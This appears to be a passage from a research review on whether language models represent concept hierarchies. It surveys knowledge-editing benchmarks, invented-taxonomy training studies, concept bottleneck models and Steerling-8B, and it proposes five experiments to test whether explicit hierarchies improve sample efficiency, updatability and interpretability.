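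None of these interventions tests a link between parent and child. If Gemma used such a link, changing the parent should also change what the model infers about the child, and switching to a wrongly chosen parent should not have the same effect. Features can be real and affect the model's output even if the tree's links reflect only which topics occur together in text. Training named layers of concepts into a model would address this problem by making its output depend on those layers.

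### Reading features with and without a tree

The evidence that trees help a reader is also indirect. Trees bring no consistent advantage in automated tests of single features. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka and flat features scored about the same. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the Tree SAE scored five points below the flat SAE, and AG-SAE scored six points above it. The judge sees one feature at a time, so these tests could not detect a benefit from seeing how features are related.

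The judgements of parent–child pairs do concern relations, but they only show whether two descriptions fit together. A list of related topics could score well on these judgements without helping anyone predict what the language model will write. Bussmann and colleagues leave human interpretability to future work. Grandien and colleagues caution that their own scores cannot replace human inspection, and mention a user study by Wittenmayer and colleagues that assessed feature graphs extracted from SAEs. Such a study would also need a group that works from a flat list of the same features to show that the tree itself helps.

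## Changing a category and what follows from it

Suppose a language model treats whales as fish and answers that they breathe through gills. If it links whales to a parent category and looks up breathing there, changing the parent from fish to mammal should also correct the answer about breathing. If it stores each fact about whales separately, someone has to correct each wrong fact individually.

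In tests on a language model from 2023, changing a thing's category updated fewer than half of the properties that should have changed with it. Models with an explicit layer of concepts let a person correct a concept and recompute the answer, but the correction usually affects only one prediction. We know of no study that tests whether an explicit hierarchy makes lasting changes easier.

### From Siamese cat to dog

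The parent swaps in Llama did not show whether a city reassigned to Japan also takes on the yen. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a benchmark for questions of this kind. It has 41 categories in six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles. Each category has four members, two well known and two obscure. Moving every member to every other category in its group gives 976 edits, and 9,168 questions test what follows from them.

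One of the edits is "A Siamese is a kind of dog." The researchers change the model so that it gives "dog" as the category of a Siamese, without adding any information about dogs. The model passes if it then gives "bark" a higher probability than "chirp", "meow" or "moo" as the ending of "A sound a Siamese makes is". It should also answer that a baby Siamese is a puppy. Cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, so its answers about a Siamese's fur and legs should not change.

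Powell and colleagues tried three ways of editing Llama-2 7B. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new fact. ROME makes a small, targeted change to the weights of a feed-forward layer, so that the name "Siamese" retrieves the new category. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog" before each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

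| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay the same | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

Guessing would get about 25% of the properties right, so fine-tuning changed the category almost every time with no sign that the model inferred anything from the change. ROME's 43% includes the 22% of edits that failed. If the model still scored its unedited 14% after those, it got about 51% right after successful edits (0.78 × 0.51 + 0.22 × 0.14 = 0.43). Edits worked slightly better on obscure members of a category than on well-known ones (45% against 40% with ROME).

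These edits mostly worked in one direction, although a link between two nodes could be followed in both. When the question started from the category, as in "One type of dog is a", fine-tuning succeeded 5% of the time and ROME 10%. In-context editing scored 100%, probably because the right answer was already in the prompt.

Some failures may have causes other than inheritance. Powell and colleagues don't report checking whether Llama-2 could correctly identify the properties of the new category, and a model that can't produce the word for a baby dog can't apply it to a Siamese reclassified as a dog. The property lists also have gaps. "Is a mammal" is on the published list for dogs but not on the one for cats, so by the benchmark's definition it should change when a cat becomes a dog.

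The human figure comes from 19 people who each answered 100 questions. Their instructions were to assume that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, with the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales. The model received only the one-line supposition. The people also reasoned from a supposition without revising any belief, so their score is a better standard for in-context editing than for changes to a model's weights.

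TAXI measures only part of updatability. It doesn't test whether a model still predicts that other cats meow after an edit reclassifies the Siamese as a dog. It also doesn't test updates to the category itself, such as whether a new fact about all birds extends to canaries. We know of no rerun on a current model, so the percentages may not hold for 2026 models.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the consequences of a wider range of facts. They drew 4,000 edits from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote rules for what should follow from each. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. It leads to six kinds of question:

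| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas |
| Facts about the new sibling | Nicholas's profession is a profession of one of Prince's siblings |
| Facts that lead to Prince | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Other names | Nicholas is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Other siblings | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
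| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose relevant facts the model already knew before the edit. Missing knowledge is therefore less likely to explain the failures here than in TAXI. Methods that change the weights still averaged only 38% to 66% over the six tests, depending on the model and the kind of fact. In-context editing again did better, beating ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

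ROME also damaged facts that it should have left alone. For edits about famous subjects in LLaMA, it preserved only 21% of the answers about other relations, compared with 78% for in-context editing. On logical consequences, the scores were 22% and 57%. Cohen and colleagues also read a sample of ROME's failures in LLaMA. The model had kept its old answer in about a fifth of them. In the rest, it gave no answer, a wrong name or unrelated text.

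*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that the problem remains. It applies Cohen and colleagues' tests to models that fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. An improved editing method made many more edits succeed, but on the edits that had worked both with and without the improvement, accuracy on logical consequences stayed at 33% for one model and 50% for the other. These figures are based on only nine and eight edits, respectively.

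*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts which facts an edit will disturb from how entangled the facts' representations are, using a collection of 11,427 facts. Its predictions' rank correlation with the observed effects was on average 62% higher than that of GradSim, an earlier method. The paper also reports effects far outside the neighbourhood that an edit should reach. If entanglement determines where an edit spreads, an edit can reach facts that don't follow from it and miss facts that do.

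### Inheritance or resemblance

A model can extend a property of birds to robins because robins resemble other birds, without using the category. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) examines the roles of category membership and similarity in four language models. The models extended a property from a category to a member more readily when the two were more similar, and similarity accounted for many of their errors. Interventions on the hidden states supported this result, showing that the subspaces responsible for these judgements reflected both taxonomic relations and similarity.

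This may explain part of the TAXI result. Telling a model that a Siamese is a dog changes its category but leaves most of its resemblance to cats in place. A model that relies partly on resemblance would keep answering that it meows.

The two routes are hard to separate with real animals, because nobody controls which facts about them a model has read. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) therefore uses an invented taxonomy. Eight made-up creatures are the leaves of a binary tree with three levels of branching, and creatures on the same branch share made-up properties. The researchers wrote these facts as ordinary sentences and mixed them into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of openly released language models. The facts accounted for about 2–4% of the tokens, and none mentioned a category.

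One extra property, "chubbles bragely", occurred in training with only one creature, the bisder. The test was whether the model would extend it to the ruper, the bisder's nearest relative. Sobotka and colleagues compared this with properties $C_i$ that they had taught for more distant creatures:

$$\text{advantage} = \log p(\text{chubbles bragely} \mid \text{ruper}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(C_i \mid \text{ruper})$$

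An advantage of 1 means the close relative's property is about 2.7 times as probable as a typical property of a distant one. The advantage was positive but vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the categories. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, clustering the creatures' hidden states recovered the whole tree. The same procedure had failed before training, so the clustering method did not create the tree.

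With the same invented data, larger models had a smaller advantage. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise the facts one by one before it needs to represent what the creatures have in common. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models memorised faster and generalised more slowly. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's edits spread better in larger models. However, the models they compared also differed in training data, and the edited facts were ones the models had learned long before.

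The researchers then trained models on a second taxonomy that put the same creatures into different groups. The models gradually lost the old grouping, but this is weak evidence of a conflict because they also lost it when the invented sentences stopped. However, they learned the new grouping less well than models that had never learned the old one, so an existing category does seem to interfere with its replacement. The regrouping also took thousands of training steps on a full set of facts, whereas a stored hierarchy should require changing only one link. By contrast, a taxonomy implied by the prompt overrode the learned one immediately, which fits the success of in-context editing.

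None of this establishes that the models store a link to a parent category. Creatures in the same group share more properties, so their hidden states become similar, and that similarity alone may cause a new fact about one to spread to the others.

### Correcting a concept in an image model

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the intermediate concepts explicit. Suppose the model has to name the dish that someone could make from the food in a picture of a kitchen. It first estimates whether the picture contains vegetables, cheese and so on, then calculates the dish from these estimates alone, typically as a weighted sum. If the model misses the vegetables, a person can correct that estimate and the model recalculates the dish.

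Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, added parents and children. They worked with images, so their results do not carry over directly to language models. Their starting point is a flat model that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and for which people have labelled only broad concepts such as "contains vegetables". A procedure called Concept Splitting then finds the finer ones:

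1. Collect the flat model's vectors for "contains vegetables" from all the pictures in which it detects vegetables, and separately from those in which it doesn't.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each set.
3. Treat each feature as a possible sub-concept, such as onions or carrots, and label the pictures by whether the feature is active.
4. Train a new, hierarchical model on the original labels and the new ones.

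In the hierarchical model, called HiCEM, the vector for a parent that is present is a mixture of its children's vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

$$v_{\text{vegetables}} = \sum_j p_j\, v_j$$

If onions have a probability of 0.3 and carrots 0.8, the vector is $0.3\,v_{\text{onions}} + 0.8\,v_{\text{carrots}}$. When a person marks onions as present, the model correctly marks vegetables as present too. But it also sets every other vegetable to zero, which removes the carrots and leaves only $v_{\text{onions}}$. This rule works for mutually exclusive children, such as species of bird, but it is wrong for a kitchen that has both vegetables.

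The paper's best comparison is between HiCEM and a flat model with the same broad and discovered concepts side by side. Correcting the broad concepts helped HiCEM about as much as it helped ordinary flat models. Correcting the discovered concepts raised HiCEM's accuracy more than that of the flat model with the same concepts on two datasets, bird species and computer-generated kitchens. HiCEM had more room to improve on the birds, where it started at 74% and the flat model at 79%. The two started almost level on the kitchens, at 65% and 66%, so that result is better evidence for the hierarchy. Some corrections had no effect or made the prediction slightly worse.

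Hill and colleagues evaluated only the discovered concepts that matched an entry on a list they had prepared, which leaves out any that meant nothing to a person. ImageNet has no such list, so they asked 20 people, who accepted the name of a sub-concept as an example of its parent (or as the same thing) 68% of the time, against 4% for random words. The participants agreed that a picture showed its supposed sub-concept in 55% of cases. Random words are an easy baseline. Names taken from random pictures of the parent concept would have been a harder one, because almost any name that fits a picture of a dog will relate to dogs.

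*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), by the same researchers, adds another level to the hierarchy. Starting from broad labels such as "contains fruit", the method uses a two-level sparse autoencoder modelled on H-SAE to find apples and then red apples. The deeper model combines the children's vectors in a learned layer instead of adding them up, which could let someone add onions to the model's representation of a picture without removing carrots. It recognised kinds of ingredient and their varieties about equally well, and its accuracy on the final task was within one percentage point of HiCEM's.

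But correcting its discovered concepts sometimes lowered accuracy, most noticeably on the kitchen pictures that the researchers had designed to have this extra level. They suspect that errors or biases in the automatically generated labels are to blame. If a feature labelled "red apple" really responds to red things on a worktop, a person who correctly reports a red apple gives the model misleading information and can make its prediction worse.

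### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, has explicit concepts on a far larger scale. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, another language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages of text. Clustering and filtering reduced these to just over 33,000 concepts, and an automatic annotator then marked where they occur in more than a trillion tokens of training text. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B also learned about 100,000 further concepts without labels, including one for British spelling.

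The concepts form a layer between the transformer and the output. In simplified form, the score of a word $y$ is

$$\text{logit}(y) = \sum_{c} a_c\,(e_c \cdot u_y) + r \cdot u_y$$

where $a_c$ is the activation of concept $c$, $e_c$ is its vector, $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the word, and $r$ is a residual for whatever the concepts don't cover. If a concept for dogs has an activation of 2 and its vector's dot product with that of "bark" is 1.5, it adds 3 to the score of "bark". Switching the concept off therefore divides the odds of "bark" against a word that the concept doesn't affect by about 20. Nobody has to retrain the model for this.

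The concept layer comes after the transformer's layers, so changing a concept can affect later reasoning only through the words that the model generates and then takes as input. Turning up a concept for mammals makes words about mammals more likely, whatever the text is about. It doesn't move the whale from one category to another, because the transformer has already computed whatever it will about whales by that point.

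Guide Labs has a taxonomy of concepts, which it "imposed on the library" of 33,000, but sorting the labels doesn't make the model use the taxonomy. Steerling-8B's output is a sum over concepts, and the company's account of the discovered concepts describes known concepts, discovered concepts and a residual, without mentioning parents or children. Steerling-8B is therefore a test of explicit concepts, but so far not of an explicit hierarchy.

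The company reports a modest loss in performance, with Steerling-8B scoring within about 10% of the benchmark average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It also reports that larger versions predict concepts more accurately and rely less on the residual. The discovered concepts scored lower than the labelled ones on a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, but a language model rated the two groups as similarly clear and useful.

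### Fixing a concept's place in advance

Developers must find and interpret a trained model's features before they can edit them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, proposes deciding in advance where a concept will be represented. During training, a penalty pulls examples of the concept towards a chosen point, without constraining where the model represents everything else. A developer who later wanted to suppress the concept would know where to find it.

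The experiment used a network with a few hundred parameters that compresses colours into four numbers. Pure red was labelled as red only half the time, but it still ended up near its chosen point and formed a colour wheel with the other vivid colours. Other penalties helped considerably to form the wheel, by pushing vivid colours into a plane and giving all vectors about the same length. The post fixes the positions of single concepts only, without links from parents to children. It leaves for later work suppressing a concept, deleting it and applying the method to transformers.

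### One prediction or every later one

Telling HiCEM that a picture contains onions corrects its answer for that picture. The weights stay the same, so the model may miss the onions in the next one. Adjusting a concept in Steerling-8B and in-context editing also work only as long as someone keeps applying them. Fine-tuning and ROME change the model permanently, but in TAXI both were worse at carrying a change through the model's answers than prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. ROME also did worse than in-context editing in the ripple-effect tests.

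This may matter little for a fixed set of facts, because a developer can add the same line to every prompt. It matters more for thousands of corrections, which would have to share limited space in the prompt and might contradict one another.

A concept bottleneck does allow lasting changes. If a linear layer predicts the dish from the concepts, changing the weight between cheese and risotto affects the prediction for every later picture. But Hill and colleagues tested corrections to individual predictions, not changes to these weights. Their comparison of HiCEM with the flat model that has the same concepts is the closest we know of to a fair test of updatability. We know of no study that makes the same lasting change in two matched models, one with an explicit hierarchy and one without, and counts the other answers that change.

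## Experiments that would test the claim

We propose five experiments, one of which makes a lasting change to two matched models. Other researchers have carried out parts of these experiments, some in 2026, but we know of no study that completes any of the five. Experiments 1 and 2 test whether transformers form latent hierarchies and use them. Experiments 3 to 5 test whether an explicit hierarchy lets a model learn from less data, makes it easier to update and helps people understand it.

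| Experiment | If the claim is right | If the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Creatures with the same defined parent get similar hidden states | Creatures that appear in the same sentences get similar hidden states, whatever their definitions |
| 2. Use | A new parent brings its properties with it, and nothing else changes | Only the parent's name changes, or unrelated answers change too |
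| 3. Sample efficiency | Correct trees save text, and wrong trees do not | Wrong trees save as much as correct ones, or no tree saves any |
| 4. Updating | With explicit links, a parent with 64 children takes no more examples to update than one with 4 | Explicit links reduce neither the examples needed nor the side effects |
| 5. Interpretability | Judges who see the tree make the best predictions | Judges do as well with a flat list or a shuffled tree |

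### 1. Definitions against word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart trace the hierarchy in Gemma's vectors to word co-occurrence. English is a poor place to test this, because words with related definitions also tend to occur together. An invented taxonomy can separate the two. Suppose that the definitions make the bisder and the ruper plonks, and the hodger and the pirer drells. The rest of the text pairs the creatures differently, putting the bisder with the hodger and the ruper with the pirer:

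```
Definition    A bisder is a kind of plonk and fears every drell.
Definition    A hodger is a kind of drell and fears every plonk.
Other text    The bisder and the hodger slept by the river.
```

Each definition mentions both categories, so every creature occurs equally often with "plonk" and "drell". This removes the main confound, because if the bisder and the ruper appeared only with "plonk", the definitions would create the co-occurrence they are supposed to compete with. The order of the two category names should also vary, so that their distance from the creature's name doesn't indicate its category. As a check, researchers can train word2vec on the same text; it should group the bisder with the hodger.

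The experiment needs four versions of the text: one in which definitions and co-occurrence conflict, one in which they agree, one with only definitions, and one with only co-occurrence. The conflicting version should be tested with several proportions of definitions, because a model might follow co-occurrence just because definitions are rare.

Sobotka and colleagues provide most of the method. Their text contained no definitions, so it could not separate the two explanations, but they note that category labels would fit into the same design. One of their runs with the 160-million-parameter Pythia covers 10,000 steps of 65,536 tokens, or 655 million tokens, which a university group could afford. Models that had trained for longer tended to generalise along the taxonomy more strongly, so a late checkpoint is the better starting point. The invented sentences also can't be too sparse, because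 when they were, the models failed to memorise even the facts they had seen.

Researchers can cluster the creatures' hidden states to find out which tree a model has learned. The clustering method that Sobotka and colleagues used always returns a balanced binary tree. Eight creatures can form 8!/2⁷ = 315 such trees, so a random one would match the defined tree about once in 315 attempts. If every creature's name is a single new token, researchers can also cluster the unembedding vectors. These vectors might follow co-occurrence while the middle layers follow the definitions, in which case each explanation would be right about a different part of the model.

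The strongest evidence against a latent taxonomy would be a model that answers questions about the definitions correctly but whose hidden states follow co-occurrence in every proportion. Its predictions about new properties should then follow co-occurrence too. Given only that the bisder has some new property, the model would extend it to the hodger but not to the ruper.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) have already built a larger dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 real categories of animals and objects, with the words replaced by nonsense. In the hardest test, the articles state only a category's parent, and the model has to infer the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly on this test after fine-tuning, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped. A definition alone may therefore teach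 a model little. *Latent learning* (2025) trains models from scratch on two versions of these data with different associative cues. Adding a third version, with cues that point to the wrong tree, would make this a larger form of Experiment 1.

### 2. Swapping a parent and nothing else

When Sakata and colleagues swapped parents in Llama and Qwen, they checked only whether the parent's name changed. Experiment 2 would repeat such a swap and check what follows from it. Researchers would subtract the vector for bird from the hidden state of "canary", add the vector for fish, and ask three kinds of question:

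- **Inherited properties.** Does a canary have gills? If the prompt says that fish are "daxable", is a canary daxable?
- **Sibling distinctions.** If the canary and the robin have both become fish, is the canary still the yellow one?
- **Unrelated facts.** Are canaries still named after a group of islands?

Because "daxable" is a made-up property, no model can have stored it under canary, so the model has to infer it from the category. The model could have stored how canaries breathe as a separate fact. If only the made-up property changes with the new parent category, the model uses categories to reason about new information but stores familiar facts separately for each animal.

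The main confound is that things can resemble members of a category without belonging to it. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 kinds of object, and rates how similar each is to various categories. On one of its scales, the similarity to bird is 0.92 for a bee and 0.82 for a penguin. A vector that means "resembles a bird" would therefore apply more to bees than to penguins, while one that means "is a bird" would do the reverse. One control swap should use a resemblance vector estimated from things outside the category, a second should use a random direction, and a third should use the direction that makes the word "fish" more likely. All the swaps should be the same size.

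That study has already done part of the experiment. It trained an intervention to change whether a model treats one thing as a kind of another, then checked whether the answer about "daxable" changed to match. At the best place in Gemma 2 9B, this worked for 85% of a balanced set of pairs, but only 67% when the pairs were members that don't resemble their category and non-members that do. Success was also lower in a control where the intervention had to produce two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", instead of yes and no. The intervention switched a yes–no relation on or off but did not give anything a new parent, and the questions did not cover sibling distinctions or unrelated facts.

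The study's 4,032 pairs would be enough for Experiment 2, and TAXI's lists would supply real properties. The experiment doesn't require training a language model, so open models with two to nine billion parameters are feasible. The claim would fail if the inherited properties changed no more than they do when researchers merely make the word "fish" more likely.

### 3. How much text a correct tree saves

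This experiment compares training with correct parse trees, random trees, right-branching trees and no trees. For the random trees, each sentence can take the tree of another sentence with the same number of words, which keeps the usual mix of shapes.

The trees should be used only to guide training, as in Tree-Planted Transformers, and not appear in the text as brackets. All four models then read text of the same length, so they use almost the same compute. Their losses are also directly comparable, because calculating them doesn't require adding up the probabilities of many possible trees.

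What matters is how the saving changes with the amount of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) models the loss as a sum of three terms: a floor, a term that shrinks with model size, and a term that shrinks with the amount of text $D$. If all the models are the same size, the first two terms can be combined into one constant:

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

The exponent 0.28 is the value that *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists for the 2022 fit. Suppose that correct trees make $B$ 5% lower. The amount of text $D'$ that the model with trees needs to match the plain model then follows from

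$$\frac{0.95\,B}{D'^{\,0.28}} = \frac{B}{D^{0.28}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D'}{D} = 0.95^{1/0.28} \approx 0.83$$

The trees save about 17% of the text, and $D$ has dropped out, so the saving is the same at every size. Now suppose instead that the trees raise the exponent from 0.28 to 0.30, and that the two models are level at 10 million words. The saving then grows with the amount of text:

| Text for the plain model | Saved if $B$ is 5% lower | Saved if the exponent is 0.30 |
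|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 17% | 0% |
| 100 million words | 17% | 14% |
| 1 billion words | 17% | 26% |
| 10 billion words | 17% | 37% |
| 1 trillion words | 17% | 54% |

An experiment at 100 million words could hardly distinguish these cases, because the losses above the floor would differ by only about half a percent. But for a developer with a trillion words, one case saves about 170 billion words and the other about 540 billion. The saving could also shrink as the amount of text grows. The lead on BLiMP narrows in the larger models of Wang and colleagues, which suggests that it might. A gain at one size is therefore weak evidence of the gain at another.

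Researchers disagree about whether design choices can change the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) treats exponents as largely fixed and expects architecture and data to change only coefficients such as $B$. But Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report a better exponent for transformers that gain layers during training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match them at $10^{20}$ operations and 1.8 times as much at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites models of the forces between atoms, where building in the symmetries of the task changed the exponents. The convolutional networks whose windows matched the Random Hierarchy Model are a similar case. Correct parse trees might also change the exponent for English, but nobody has measured this.

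Poor training settings can make a scaling exponent look worse than it is, so Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately. Experiment 3 should do the same for each kind of tree. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) cautions that perfect tuning at every model size might remove one of the power laws. The safest measure is therefore how much text each model needs to reach the same loss, because it doesn't depend on a formula.

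The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, offers a suitable scale. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, which allow 10 million and 100 million words. Models may read their text about ten times, for a total of 100 million or 1 billion words. These budgets differ only by a factor of ten, and the formula assumes fresh text, because repeated text is less useful. A better plan is a single pass over 10 million, 30 million, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion words, adding web text for the larger sizes.

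Four kinds of training, five sizes and five seeds make 100 runs. Assuming 100 million parameters, 1.3 tokens per word and the usual six operations per parameter per token, the runs need about $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations in total, excluding tuning. That is less than a quarter of the $10^{20}$ operations at which Chen and colleagues compare single models.

The parser is the main confound. About 58 million of the 100 million words in the BabyLM corpus are conversation or film subtitles, and a parser trained on news may handle them badly, which would introduce errors into the "correct" trees. Right-branching trees are also partly correct, since English phrases often branch to the right. Researchers should check a sample of the parses by hand and report how much the two sets of trees overlap.

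Published studies already include some of the needed controls. Zhao and colleagues tested trees with a fixed shape, and Yang and colleagues tested correct trees at 10 million words. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds trees to models already trained. Scores fell with weaker parsers, fell clearly with random trees, and fell most with permuted trees. These results suggest that correct trees matter. However, wrong trees may hurt a model even if correct trees don't reduce the amount of text it needs, so a comparison with a model without trees is essential.

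The experiment could measure loss as well as scores on BLiMP, which tests grammar, and COMPS, which tests knowledge of concepts' properties. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses both benchmarks at this scale. Parse trees should help more with BLiMP than with COMPS, because they contain no taxonomy of concepts. The claim about sample efficiency would fail if random or right-branching trees reduced the training text needed as much as correct trees did, or if the reductions were no larger than the differences between seeds.

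### 4. Changing one fact about a parent

Experiment 4 uses models that have learned about the same invented creatures, with 4, 16 or 64 kinds of plonk. Researchers then train each model on new sentences saying that plonks, which used to sleep at night, now sleep by day. The first sentences are about plonks in general, and researchers add sentences about individual kinds if these are not enough. The main measure is how many sentences it takes until the model's answers change to "by day" for 90% of the kinds that the new sentences haven't mentioned. This number should grow with the number of kinds if the model stores the habit separately for each kind, but should not depend on it if the model stores the habit once, under plonk.

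There are four models to compare:

- an ordinary transformer
- a transformer with a layer of concepts in which every child's vector includes its parent's
- the same model without the links between parents and children
- the same model with the links shuffled

The main confound is extra information. Building the links gives the model facts about which creature belongs where, so the other models must get the same facts, as sentences or labels. Otherwise, an advantage could come from the extra information rather than the hierarchy.

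The experiment should score side effects separately. It should include a kind of plonk that the models learned as an exception, like ostriches among birds, and check that the models' predictions about its habits stay the same. It should also check predictions about other creatures and the loss on ordinary text. It should repeat the tests after a thousand steps of ordinary training, because the invented knowledge in Sobotka and colleagues' models faded within a few hundred steps once the sentences teaching it stopped.

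A model could also pass by answering "by day" to everything. Subtracting the change among other creatures from the change among plonks would correct for this. Existing benchmarks have the same weakness. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers in the ripple-effect benchmark by Cohen and colleagues appear word for word in the edit.

*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) has already varied the level of the edit and the number of examples, but it did not compare models with and without an explicit hierarchy. With one editing method, accuracy on facts at the top of a biology hierarchy rose from 35.2 with one training example to 38.9 with 1,000, then fell to 20.3 with 10,000. At the lowest level, the figures were 42.1, 46.2 and 40.5. More examples can make an edit worse, so researchers should test after every few examples, not only at the end.

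The nonsense categories of Lampinen and colleagues would suit this experiment because they come with inherited properties, although some parent categories would need more children. Models of 160 million and one billion parameters are a sensible choice, and testing two sizes matters because larger models tended to memorise invented facts individually. It would count against the claim if the model without links needed no more examples and caused no more side effects than the model with them.

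### 5. Predicting interventions from a tree

In Experiment 5, judges predict what happens when researchers switch off a feature of a sparse autoencoder. One group sees the features as a tree, another sees the same features and descriptions as a flat list, and a third sees a tree of the same shape with the features shuffled. Researchers could take the trees from the designs by Muchane and colleagues or Cao and colleagues, after checking them against the seven requirements that Grandien and colleagues set out.

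Suppose researchers switch off a feature for birds in a passage about an eagle, then ask judges whether "talons" or "summit" loses more probability. Nearly all will choose "talons", whether or not they are shown the feature tree, because the word "birds" is enough to answer the question. This is the main confound, and it is worse when the judges are language models.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifiers got half of the test cases wrong, so a model that always gave the right category would have scored 50%. On several datasets, a model given only the names of the categories scored over 70%, so it must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations changed its predictions only slightly.

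Hiding the category names did not solve the problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then merely revealed which category each hidden label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors, a baseline that leaks the labels, and several language models as judges.

In the tree experiment, common sense should give the wrong answer to half of the questions. Judges should answer every question twice, first without the features and then with them, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and language models as judges. Another group should see a tree that somebody drew from the feature descriptions without looking at the model. If this tree helps just as much, the benefit comes from a sensible arrangement and not from anything the researchers found in the model.

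Tidy presentation alone may help little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the evidence for a prediction as fluent text hardly helped a judge predict a model's answers. The information in the evidence mattered more.

People should make the final judgement, since Muchane and colleagues warn that automated scores can mislead, particularly for abstract features. The experiment needs about 360 independent answers per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so 30 people answering 20 questions each would be a reasonable minimum.

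The claim would fail if the flat list or the shuffled tree worked as well as the real tree. The real tree could do worse than the list, because judges who see a tree would expect switching off a parent to also remove the effects of its children. If the language model has no such link, they would reach the wrong answer.
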